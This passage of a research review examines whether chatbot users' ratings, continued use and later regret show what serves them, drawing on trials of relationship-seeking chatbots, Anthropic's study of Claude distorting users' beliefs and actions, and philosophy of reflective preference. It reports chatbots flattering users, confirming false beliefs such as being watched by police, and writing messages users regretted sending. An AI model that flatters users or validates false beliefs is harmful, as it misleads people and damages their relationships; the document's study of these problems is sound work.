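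This answer is reasonable but limited. The sense of being understood fell over time with every version, and fell faster the more relationship-seeking the version was, but it was still about 10 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions. Twenty short conversations on topics from a fixed list are also a poor test of friendship. Few new acquaintances would improve someone's mental health in a month of ten-minute chats. The relationship-seeking versions offered little beyond their initial appeal in that time, but the results don't show whether a longer relationship would have offered more.

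### What the schedule hides

The researchers paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, and 91% of those who began were still taking part in the final session. This helped the experiment because bored participants kept giving ratings, but it also means that attendance is not evidence that participants wanted to use the chatbot. Outside a trial, people who tire of a chatbot can skip a day and come back when they feel like it, so their liking might fall less than it did on a fixed schedule.

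The schedule could also have made wanting look weaker than it would be in ordinary use. Rats that can take cocaine in bursts with pauses show stronger sensitisation than rats with continuous access, and cues that only sometimes lead to a reward can be more attractive than reliable ones. A chatbot on a phone, with notifications and a visible icon, creates more of these conditions than a daily appointment does. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see AI dependence, suggests that how often people use AI, and whether that increases over time, are better signs of possible dependence than session length. Kirk and colleagues had fixed the frequency of use, so they could not observe either sign. A trial in which people opened the chatbot whenever they liked, and rated it each time, would be a much better test of whether they came back more while enjoying it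 less.

According to the published summary of a talk by Gausen (2025), *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, the AI Security Institute's work revealed "addiction-like patterns". Kirk and colleagues are more careful, pointing out that larger doses usually strengthen an addiction, whereas their strongest dose put people off, and that severe addiction involves continuing despite harm, which they did not find. They think it more likely that heavy use crowds out better ways of spending time.

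### People who decide how much to chat

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that gave users more choice over how long they used a chatbot. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and let them continue for as long as they wished. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

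People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, so most did little more than they had to. Those with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Because people were assigned to formats at random, we can attribute these differences to the format, with two reservations. Speaking may simply take longer than reading, and only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, so the groups may no longer have been alike by the end.

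The finding that drew the most concern was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The study can't show that the extra time caused this, because participants chose how long to talk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion paper, reports that people with less social contact at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, so the link may partly reflect isolation leading to more use. Among participants with similar daily use, those given the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than those who used text. But the voice affected how long people talked, so this comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment.

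The companion paper also covers ordinary use outside an experiment. OpenAI followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months and used software to label their conversations for signs such as affection or seeking support. The typical user showed most of these signs rarely or never, but the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the signs became less common or stayed level for most users but increased for a small group. OpenAI could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in their lives was responsible. If wanting does outgrow liking in a few vulnerable people, as the theory predicts, an A/B test that reports only an average could easily miss them.

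The longest study followed people who had chosen to use a companion app. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 331 were still using chatbots. People who had used them more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, but people who had used them mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to have done so.

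People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and intensive use at that point was associated with slightly lower well-being. Through this indirect link, someone one standard deviation above average in early use would have an estimated well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower, and early use had no clear direct link to later well-being. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the association to spending less time with other people in person. However, they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others first and then turned to chatbots. The results are also less certain because 63% of participants dropped out, although the researchers tried to correct for this. The study shows that intensive use can last, but it didn't measure liking, so it can't show whether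 people who kept using chatbots intensively still enjoyed them.

### Liking is not endorsement

Changes in how much people want and like a chatbot don't show whether they approve of what is happening to them, so they don't establish that a company should keep the users whose wanting and liking rise together and worry only about the rest. Some of the 45.2% who grew fonder of the chatbot and sadder to leave it may have been uneasy about becoming attached to software. Some of the 23.0% may have thought the conversations worth having, as a bereaved person might who no longer looks forward to a support group but would be sorry to lose it. According to *Addiction*, an article on whether addicts act from choice or compulsion, sensitisation can drive behaviour independently of both what a person likes and what they judge to be good.

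Before the trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to describe their ideal AI assistant, including whether it should be warm or cold and more like a tool or a friend. Across both studies, 56% fell into a group that was broadly enthusiastic about human-like AI and 44% into a sceptical one. These answers are closer to endorsement than ratings given just after a chat are, because people were considering what they wanted in general. But participants answered before spending a month with the chatbot, when they could not yet know how their liking for it would fade or how much they would mind losing it.

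## Do users later regret conversations that they rated highly?

People who describe their ideal chatbot before using one have to guess how they will feel about it, while those who look back on a conversation may know how its advice turned out. Some of them wish they had not taken it. Regret is the judgement that one would be better off having chosen differently, so it differs from the distress of people who lost GPT-4o because of a choice OpenAI made. Someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice does not endorse that choice on reflection, even if they rated the conversation highly at the time.

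### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

The largest search for such regret is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic at the time. The team looked for three kinds of distortion. A conversation distorts a user's beliefs if it leaves them with a less accurate picture of the world. It distorts their value judgements if it leads them to adopt a view of what is right or important that isn't really theirs, and it distorts their actions if it leads them to do something that doesn't fit their own values.

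Anthropic illustrates all three with a person wondering whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about their suitability for other work. It might lead them to put pay and titles above the creative work they care about more. Or it might write a cover letter that leaves out their real motives, and they might send it unchanged.

Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the team mainly measured each conversation's potential to lead to distortion. One model filtered out routine requests such as coding help, and another graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The team also searched for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user writing that they had sent a message Claude had written and wished they hadn't.

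For ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of 563,612 conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, in which users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of these ratings were positive. The last two rows of the table compare each group with that baseline.

| | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential, December sample | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
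| Moderate or severe potential, December sample | About 7,200 conversations | About 7,900 | About 13,200 |
| Signs that it happened, December sample | 0.048%, or about 720 | None found | 0.018%, or about 270 |
| Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Above baseline | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Ratings where there were signs that it happened | Above baseline | Below baseline | Below baseline |

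Many of the roughly 270 people in the actions group had sent a message that Claude wrote or coached them on to someone they were dating, a former partner or a relative. The researchers used a model to summarise the conversations in groups, and did not read the conversations themselves. The phrases quoted in the summaries are illustrative, not word for word. In the summary of about 50 of these cases, users said they "regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". Some had been blocked or rejected, or had made a family quarrel worse.

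Most of the people who adopted false beliefs did not express regret. Some came to believe that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and others that a dead person was alive and stalking them. They cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships and sent confrontational messages. Most still believed what Claude had confirmed, and as a group they rated Claude higher than the average user did.

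### What the ratings can't settle

The ratings in the last two rows of the table come from different conversations, and nobody followed a user from a thumbs-up to a later regret. The table therefore doesn't show whether people who like a conversation and act on it then change their minds, though some probably do.

The low ratings in the actions group also result partly from how the researchers defined it. Their grading instructions counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret or resentment, or recognised that the action did not reflect their own judgement. Suppose 100 people send a message that Claude wrote. Eighty are pleased with the result, 15 regret it but never tell Claude, and five return to the same conversation to complain. Only those five would count, and their ratings would be low even though most of the 100 were pleased. The instructions also counted value judgements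 as distorted only if the user later disowned them.

By contrast, users could meet the definition of distorted beliefs by thanking Claude for opening their eyes, and people who write that are likely to click thumbs-up. The difference between the groups is therefore less surprising than it looks, but it still shows that some people rate a conversation highly after it has seriously misled them.

The higher ratings for conversations with only potential don't have this problem, because the grades for potential did not depend on whether the user was satisfied. The pattern held across subject areas, so it can't be explained only by users being happier in some subjects than in others. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody rated an alternative reply that left more of the decision to the user. People who ask "what should I do?" may be pleased to get any clear answer. Users may also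 be more likely to give a thumbs up or down when a conversation is unusually good or bad.

The true rate of regret is probably higher than 0.018%, since the team could see regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone whose message ends a friendship, for example, has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

### Does training reward such replies?

If people rate these conversations highly, a company that trains on ratings might produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a standard preference model, a reward model trained to predict which of two replies is better. Theirs was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

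They first had Claude write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user who might, for example, want a conspiracy theory confirmed or a decision made for them. From these they picked the 360 most likely to draw a distorting reply. A Claude model then wrote 32 replies to each, and a stronger one labelled whether each reply supported the distortion. Finally, they drew N of the replies, kept the one that the preference model scored highest, and repeated this with larger values of N. A larger N gives the preference model's scores more influence over which reply is kept, so if it scored distorting replies higher, their share of the kept replies should rise with N.

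The share hardly changed. Training against this preference model therefore probably wouldn't make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't fix it either. The result is milder than one would expect from the thumbs data, perhaps because the preference model was trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

Users probably wouldn't regret all the replies labelled as distorting, though. In one of the published examples, a user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by early afternoon, can't think straight and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both replies recommend eating something, then returning to the report. One gives orders, and the preference model scored it 0.84. The other adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable, and it scored −0.14. The labelling model classed only the first as distorting, but few people would later regret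 being told to eat lunch. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their labels sometimes differed between replies with identical advice only because one included a phrase such as "but you know best".

### Most people who follow the advice are satisfied

To measure how often people regret acting on what a chatbot said, researchers have to ask everyone who acted, including those who have no complaints. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about their hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later to say whether they had followed any advice and whether it had made them feel better.

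Regret does not appear to have been widespread among participants. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. More than 60% of people reported following even advice that the researchers' software graded as hard to reverse, consequential or time-consuming. On a five-point scale, people who followed the advice rated its effect on their feelings roughly one point higher than those who didn't.

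But people in the control group who followed advice on their hobbies were just as positive about it. On a combined measure of mood and mental health, people who had discussed a personal problem were slightly worse off than the control group straight after the conversation, by 0.09 points on a standardised scale, and no different by the follow-up. In both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but they may already have been readier to change their lives. Satisfaction with the advice is therefore weak evidence that it did any good. Since the control group also used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

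The trial also carried less risk than ordinary use, because participants had only one conversation and a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. The 75.6% may be too high, because people may say they followed advice when they didn't, or when they would have done the same thing anyway. An experiment with real donations gives some reason for caution about such reports. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people considered AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but also more sycophantic. Yet their donations were much the same whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody.

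### Regretted screen time

Researchers have studied regret more closely among phone users, whom they can ask about each session within hours. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used screenshots taken every five seconds for a week on 17 people's phones. Each evening, participants reviewed the images and marked the sessions they regretted. They most regretted picking up the phone for no particular purpose and, within social media, reading comments and looking at posts that an algorithm had recommended. When they opened an app to message someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, but they regretted those sessions only slightly more.

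Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, collected ratings of 1,445 social media sessions from 21 people, most of them students. The gap between the time people had meant to spend and the time they felt they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the researchers included both in one analysis, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. An earlier study of 86,402 sessions, which Ahmed and colleagues review, found that length did not predict whether people considered a session meaningful or a problem, and that how they had come to open the app mattered more.

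Both new studies are small, but they are evidence against treating session length as a sign of harm. Someone may not regret an hour with a chatbot if they planned it, but may deeply regret ten minutes when they had meant to be asleep. The studies also suggest that regret about time can miss other problems with a conversation. If a person asks a chatbot whether they were right to shout at their brother, is told that they were, and closes the app after five minutes as they intended, this measure would count the conversation as a good one even if the answer was wrong.

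### When regret overstates harm

Psychologists distinguish between regretting how one made a decision and regretting how it turned out. Guo and colleagues call these process regret and outcome regret, and let participants report either. "It wasn't me" sounds like process regret, because the user objects to having let Claude speak for them and might have objected even if the message had worked. Process regret is better evidence that someone doesn't endorse what they did. Sharma and colleagues' grading instructions excluded pure outcome regret for value judgements. The instructions were less strict for actions, and one example that qualified was a user saying that an email Claude wrote "backfired".

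Good advice can also turn out badly. Suppose 100 people have fallen out with a sister, and a chatbot suggests that each of them write to her frankly. Seventy reconcile, and each ends up 10 points better off than if they had stayed silent. The other 30 have a worse quarrel, and each ends up 10 points worse off. On average, writing leaves people 4 points better off, and no one could have known in advance who would be unlucky. Within a week, 30 people regret taking the advice. Telling everyone to stay silent would have prevented the new quarrels and the regret over them, but also the 70 reconciliations.

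A company that wanted to minimise regret over a week would choose the second chatbot, but over a longer period it might choose differently. According to research that Guo and colleagues summarise, people regret their actions more than their failures to act in the short term, but the reverse is true in the long term. The 70 who could have made peace with their sisters might regret not doing so in ten years, well after any survey.

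Hindsight makes the two kinds of regret hard to separate. A user who writes that they should have listened to their intuition may be remembering a doubt that seemed minor until the message failed. If the recipient had replied warmly, the same user might have praised Claude for finding the right words. Researchers could check this by asking the same questions of people whose messages went well, and they have begun to build tools for collecting such delayed judgements. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of one such tool with eight people.

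Guilt can exaggerate harm in a similar way. Ahmed and colleagues found more regret about sessions that took place at night or followed the use of a work app, which they attribute to the value of what people gave up. That is plausible, but people have to imagine what they would have done instead. Someone who planned to study but spent an hour chatting to a companion app may picture an hour of steady work, even though they were too tired to do any. If the conversation cheered them up and they slept well, the hour may have been worthwhile despite their guilt the next morning.

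### When people never find out

The opposite error is probably more serious for flattery, because people can't regret being misled until they know about it. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether a friend who has gone quiet is deliberately avoiding them. In 600 cases the friend is avoiding them, and in the other 400 the friend is ill or busy. A flattering chatbot tells all 1,000 that their suspicion is correct, and they all end the friendship. Because they no longer speak to their friends, only 40 of the 400 people it misled ever learn the truth and regret what they did. The rate of regret is therefore 4%, even though the chatbot misled 40% of the people who asked.

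A candid chatbot would say that it can't tell and suggest asking the friend. Suppose everyone does. The 400 learn that nothing was wrong, while the other 600 get a painful answer, and 60 of them wish they had never asked. The candid chatbot's rate of regret is 6%, so a company that compared the two on regret alone would choose the flattering one.

The figures are invented, but some people in Sharma and colleagues' data were in much the same position as the 360 who never find out. They adopted false beliefs and went on praising Claude. A chatbot could also reduce regret by becoming more convincing. If only 20 of the 400 misled people discovered their mistake, instead of 40, regret would fall by half, but just as many people would lose a friend for no reason. Regret is therefore most informative when people have learned what happened, and a company that wanted to use it would need to check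 the facts of at least some cases itself.

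## Whose judgement counts as the user's reflective interest?

People who learn all the facts still have to decide what to make of them, and their judgement can depend on when they are asked. Suppose Nina's sister missed their mother's seventieth birthday. Nina accused her of never having cared about the family, and they haven't spoken for a month. Nina has two chatbots on her phone. One tells her that she was right to be angry and that her sister should apologise first. The other asks what might have kept her sister away and suggests ringing her. Most nights Nina opens the first one, feels better and rates the conversation highly. She doesn't know that her sister had just lost her job, couldn't afford the journey and was ashamed to admit it.

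Philosophers and economists have tried to define reflective interest precisely, but they reach different conclusions about Nina because they disagree about whose judgement counts.

### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people, unlike other animals, can want to have different desires from the ones they have. Lecture notes from Pomona College distinguish a first-order desire, which is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, from a second-order desire, which is a desire to have some first-order desire. If someone also wants that first-order desire to move them to act, they have a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand patients, but doesn't want to take the drug, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

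Frankfurt compared three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, which he experiences as "a force other than his own". The addict Frankfurt calls a wanton never considers which desire he should act on. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted.

Nina could be like any of them. She may wish she didn't need to hear she was right, may never have thought about it, or may be glad to have somewhere to go for support. She endorses her habit only in the last case, but the company's logs would look the same in all three.

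A second-order desire is still a desire, and it is not obvious why it should prevail over the others. Nina may wish she didn't want comfort, but only because her parents taught her that good daughters don't quarrel, and she may also wish she were free of that lesson. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same problem again. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. But then the authority comes from the decision, not the higher desire, and a person can decide rashly or under another's influence.

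A more promising approach is to ask what Nina values, meaning what she would defend in a calm moment as part of a good life. Her answer would be a judgement about sisters and quarrels, not about her own desires. But a chatbot that has spent a month telling her she deserves better from her family may have changed that judgement too.

### A better-informed Nina

Another approach defers to the judgement Nina would make if she knew more. Henry Sidgwick considered a version of this in the nineteenth century, in which a person's good is what they would now want if they correctly foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of all their options. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

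In 1986 Peter Railton added a useful refinement by asking what the informed person would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The refinement also matters for Nina. An informed Nina already knows why her sister stayed away, so she has no need to ring and ask, but she would probably want the actual Nina to do so.

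On this account, the nights Nina spends with the first chatbot are poor evidence of her interest, because she would probably see the quarrel differently if she knew about the lost job. The account can also support seeking comfort. If her sister had stayed away out of spite, an informed Nina might want her actual self to keep her distance and take whatever comfort she could find.

David Velleman objected in 1988 that facts don't come in a neutral form. Nina could learn about her sister's month from a bank statement, from a film of her crying in her kitchen, or from a friend who mentions it alongside every earlier birthday she missed. Each account could be accurate and vivid, but they could leave Nina wanting different things. There may then be no single answer to what she would want if fully informed. Two honest chatbots could also leave her wanting different things by giving her the same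 facts in a different order.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that a person can know some things only by living through them. To compare a reconciled life with an estranged one, the informed Nina would have to experience both. If she remembers the first while living the second, the memory changes what the second is like. If she forgets the first, she can't compare them until her memory returns, and she may then have no single point of view from which to weigh both.

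Connie Rosati further objected in 1995 that even if one person could take in all this information, it might change her so much that Nina would have no reason to defer to her. Someone who remembered a thousand possible lives might find a missed birthday trivial. Nina could fairly reply that this person is wiser than she is but doesn't share her concerns.

These objections apply most strongly to the ideal of complete information. Nina is missing only a few facts, and we can suspect that the lost job would matter to her without imagining an all-knowing version of her. A more modest standard would correct only the errors we can identify in her judgement.

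### Setting aside choices made in error

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a standard of this kind that relies on choices. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, which are features that may affect a choice but that an outside adviser treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. The time of day and the way a screen presents the options are examples. Their basic rule is roughly

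x is better than y for a person if they never choose y when x is available

If someone chooses x under some conditions and y under others, the rule doesn't rank x against y. Bernheim and Rangel then exclude "suspect" choices, in which the person misunderstood the options, from the evidence. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars after looking only to the left. This isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit, because they misunderstood their options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest identifying suspect choices with evidence about attention, memory, forecasting and learning. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that the person's other, non-suspect choices contradict.

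Suppose that Nina chooses between her two chatbots on four occasions.

| Occasion | What she believes about the first chatbot | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight, after rereading the messages | It is impartial | Flattering |
| Sunday afternoon | It is impartial | Flattering |
| Sunday afternoon, after learning more | It sides with whoever is asking | Candid |
| Midnight, after learning more | It sides with whoever is asking | Flattering |

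These choices conflict, so the rule gives no ranking. We can set the first two aside because Nina mistook a flattering chatbot for an impartial one, as many participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but the other two still conflict. If she had picked the candid chatbot both times she was informed, the rule would rank it higher, even if she had earlier picked the flattering one on a hundred nights.

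Bernheim and Rangel also consider following whichever choice a person makes most often. They object that choices can be counted in many ways, and that people may choose best under conditions that are rare. For example, one well-informed choice Nina makes on a Sunday could be better evidence of her reflective interest than a month of choices she makes at midnight.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking Nina on Sunday which of her choices should count wouldn't settle the matter, because her answer would be just another choice made at a distance from the moment. It can't establish whether distance improves her judgement, which anyone who blames the midnight choice on present bias would have to show.

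The standard is good for removing mistakes about what a chatbot is, but it helps little when a user understands the chatbot and still wants different things at different times.

### Is there a rational Nina underneath?

When a person's choices conflict, many economists try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology provides no evidence for such an agent.

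One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug would typically sell it for $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show that either figure is the mug's true value to the students.

They also describe Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the available information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do, but there may be no formula for weighing the two against each other. If there isn't, SuperReasoner could also take whichever is displayed more prominently without any error in reasoning.

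Nina might be in the same position. Even if she knew why her sister stayed away and how a phone call would probably go, she might have no settled view of how much a comforting evening is worth compared with a painful first step towards reconciliation. The critics accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as overpaying for identical electricity. Nina's belief that the first chatbot is impartial is a similar mistake, because she is wrong about a fact, but her choice between comfort and reconciliation is more like the one between cake and fruit.

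Infante and colleagues also discuss a real example of someone reflecting on conflicting preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had proposed rules for rational choice under uncertainty, considered two pairs of gambles. He preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
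|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice, because both gambles in a pair pay the same on them. On the other tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. By Savage's own rules, anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should therefore also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. After more thought, Savage switched to Gamble 3 and described this as correcting an error.

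The critics reply that dropping the preference for Gamble 1 would have removed the inconsistency just as well. Savage's reflection produced a consistent set of preferences, but nothing shows that he had held them all along or that they were the only right ones. Similarly, if Nina thinks hard about her sister and reaches a firm view, she may have formed a new preference rather than discovered one she already had.

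Scholars disagree about how far this criticism applies to Bernheim and Rangel. Infante and colleagues regard their method as similar to purification. But Bernheim and Rangel say that they respect choices as choices, not as evidence of hidden objectives, and they leave conflicts unresolved. Thoma (2021), in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics*, concludes that their framework can withstand the criticism, and that the criticism is therefore too weak a reason to adopt a more radical alternative. This seems right in Nina's case, because the rule gives no verdict where someone would have to decide for her, and so does not need to assume that she has a rational self underneath.

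The economist Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, argues for a radical alternative in which economists ask what opportunities people have instead of what they would prefer if they were rational. In a reply to critics of his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, he defends putting opportunity ahead of welfare and of particular ingredients of welfare, such as health. On this view, Nina should have both chatbots and be able to switch between them easily. She could then choose comfort at midnight and candour on Sunday without anyone having to decide which choice reflects what she really wants.

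This view is attractive because people may want others to respect their choices even when they know those choices vary with their mood. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that the opportunity approach has limits of its own. One limit seems clear in this example. As long as Nina thinks the first chatbot is impartial, her opportunities differ from the ones she thinks she has, and adding more options doesn't help her much if she misunderstands them.

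### Views that don't depend on her judgement

In two older theories of well-being, what is good for Nina doesn't depend on the judgement of any version of her. Hedonists hold that her life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for her whether or not she wants them.

The two views often agree. If the flattering chatbot leaves Nina estranged from her sister and lonely, both count that against it. They disagree if she stays estranged, never learns about the job, and is slightly happier over her lifetime than she would have been after a reconciliation. A hedonist would have to say the flattering chatbot was better for her. An objective-list theorist could say she was worse off despite her contentment, because she lost a close relationship and went on believing something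 false about her sister.

Both views would give Nina something to think about, but neither makes her approval decisive. They therefore avoid a problem that the other accounts face when using a chatbot changes what a person approves of. The hedonist still faces a similar problem, because the chatbot can also change what Nina enjoys.

### When use changes the judge

Suppose that after three months Nina's sister no longer answers messages, and Nina says she never much wanted to be close to her. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster called this kind of change an adaptive preference, comparing it to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The change happens without the person intending it, unlike a deliberate effort to want less.

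Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. People who have only adapted tend to change back when the lost option returns, whereas people who have learned something usually don't. If Nina is overjoyed when her sister rings, her indifference was probably adaptation. If she thinks about it and still prefers some distance, she may have learned something about the relationship. A company that looks only at her present preference can't tell which happened. The chatbot may also have helped cause the loss of contact by encouraging the messages that her sister stopped answering.

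L. A. Paul described a different problem in 2014. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. Paul compares this to deciding whether to become a vampire when every vampire recommends it. The person deciding can't know what being a vampire is like, and the vampires recommend it based on preferences they acquired by becoming vampires. Paul suggests basing the choice on whether one wants to discover what the new life, and the preferences that come with it, are like.

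Relying on a chatbot is a milder change than becoming a parent, and Nina can stop. But she never faced the kind of decision Paul describes. Her earlier self might have found the idea of confiding in software every night bleak, but her view changed gradually as she used the app evening after evening, and her later self finds it ordinary.

Researchers now have experimental evidence that even brief use can shift such preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of that choice, for five minutes of text messages. Their main results come from 944 people who shared an experience, in two experiments that used GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6.

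Only people who had chosen the AI rated the AI conversation above the human one on empathy, enjoyment and wish to continue. When a language model graded the AI's replies for empathy, its scores did not differ between replies to people who had chosen the AI and replies to people who hadn't. The difference in ratings therefore seems to come from how people experienced the replies.

The conversation also affected whether people would choose an AI or a human next. Of those assigned to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. The effect appeared both in people who had originally wanted the AI and in those who had wanted a human.

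Most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and found the stranger less judgemental than they had feared, rather than from AI drawing people in. Among people assigned to a human, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. About 68% of people assigned to the AI had already chosen it, so that group's share barely changed. The questions before and after were not identical, so the comparison is rough.

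Shi and colleagues also analysed preferences in OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab's four-week trial of ChatGPT. The 981 participants said before and after the trial whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, a human or both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% before, 43.2% after | 82.6% before, 72.3% after |
| Open-ended | 24.9% before, 34.4% after | 80.5% before, 75.1% after |
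| Non-personal | 20.2% before, 19.0% after | 83.1% before, 81.6% after |

Because the topics were assigned at random, this is good evidence that personal conversations moved people towards AI. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose AI at the end, though this is only a correlation. Participants reported only their intentions, and nobody tracked whom they later turned to. Even so, if Nina had been in the first group and a researcher had asked her in the final week whether it was a good idea to discuss the quarrel with a chatbot, the conversations would probably have helped to form her opinion.

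### Judging a course of events from its end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the premise that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, and ask which kinds of influence are acceptable. One of their conditions is reflective endorsement. They judge everything that happened to the person from the standpoint of the preferences that the person has at the end:

dissatisfaction with the course of events, judged by final preferences ≤ a set tolerance

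Endorsement on reflection has a clear advantage over ratings because it takes later regret into account. But suppose Nina's concern for her sister starts at 8 on a ten-point scale. With the flattering chatbot, it falls by half a point a week to 3 after ten weeks, and she has no regrets. With the candid one, it stays at 8, she rings her sister, and she regrets having waited so long. Judged by endorsement alone, the flattering chatbot does better, because it changed the person judging it.

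Kanwal and Tran anticipate this problem and add other conditions, including a limit on influence. They compare the person's expected preferences with those expected under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and add up the gaps:

total influence = gap in week 1 + gap in week 2 + … + gap in the final week

If Nina's concern would otherwise have stayed at 8, the weekly gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 5, which add up to 27.5. However pleased she was with the flattering chatbot, a limit of 10 would rule it out in the sixth week, when the total reaches 10.5.

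But the limit applies equally to good influence. Suppose instead that Nina's sister has belittled her for years, and that the quarrel was the first time Nina stood up to her. A chatbot that truthfully told Nina she was right might reduce her attachment by the same amount. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences already reflect harm, and give discrimination, addiction and violence as examples.

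Their condition on factual error better separates the two cases. It requires that the person's beliefs not be expected to become less accurate, at least where they affect the person's preferences. The chatbot fails if it persuades Nina that her sister stayed away because she didn't care, when in fact her sister had lost her job. It passes if her sister really has been cruel. But Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from this condition, and many family quarrels are partly about what people owe each other. They also accept that other conditions could be reasonable, and that nobody can say which changes in preference are improvements without making further value judgements.

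Approval from a flattered user may therefore be weak evidence that the chatbot served them well. Suppose a chatbot has served half of its users well and half badly, and 90% of the first group and 85% of the second are glad they used it. About 51% of the glad users were well served, so their approval is almost no evidence of good service. If learning the relevant facts reduced approval to 30% in the second group and left it unchanged in the first, 75% of the users who were still glad would be ones the chatbot had served well. Approval is informative to the extent that users would withhold it if the chatbot had served them badly, and flattery makes them less likely to do so.

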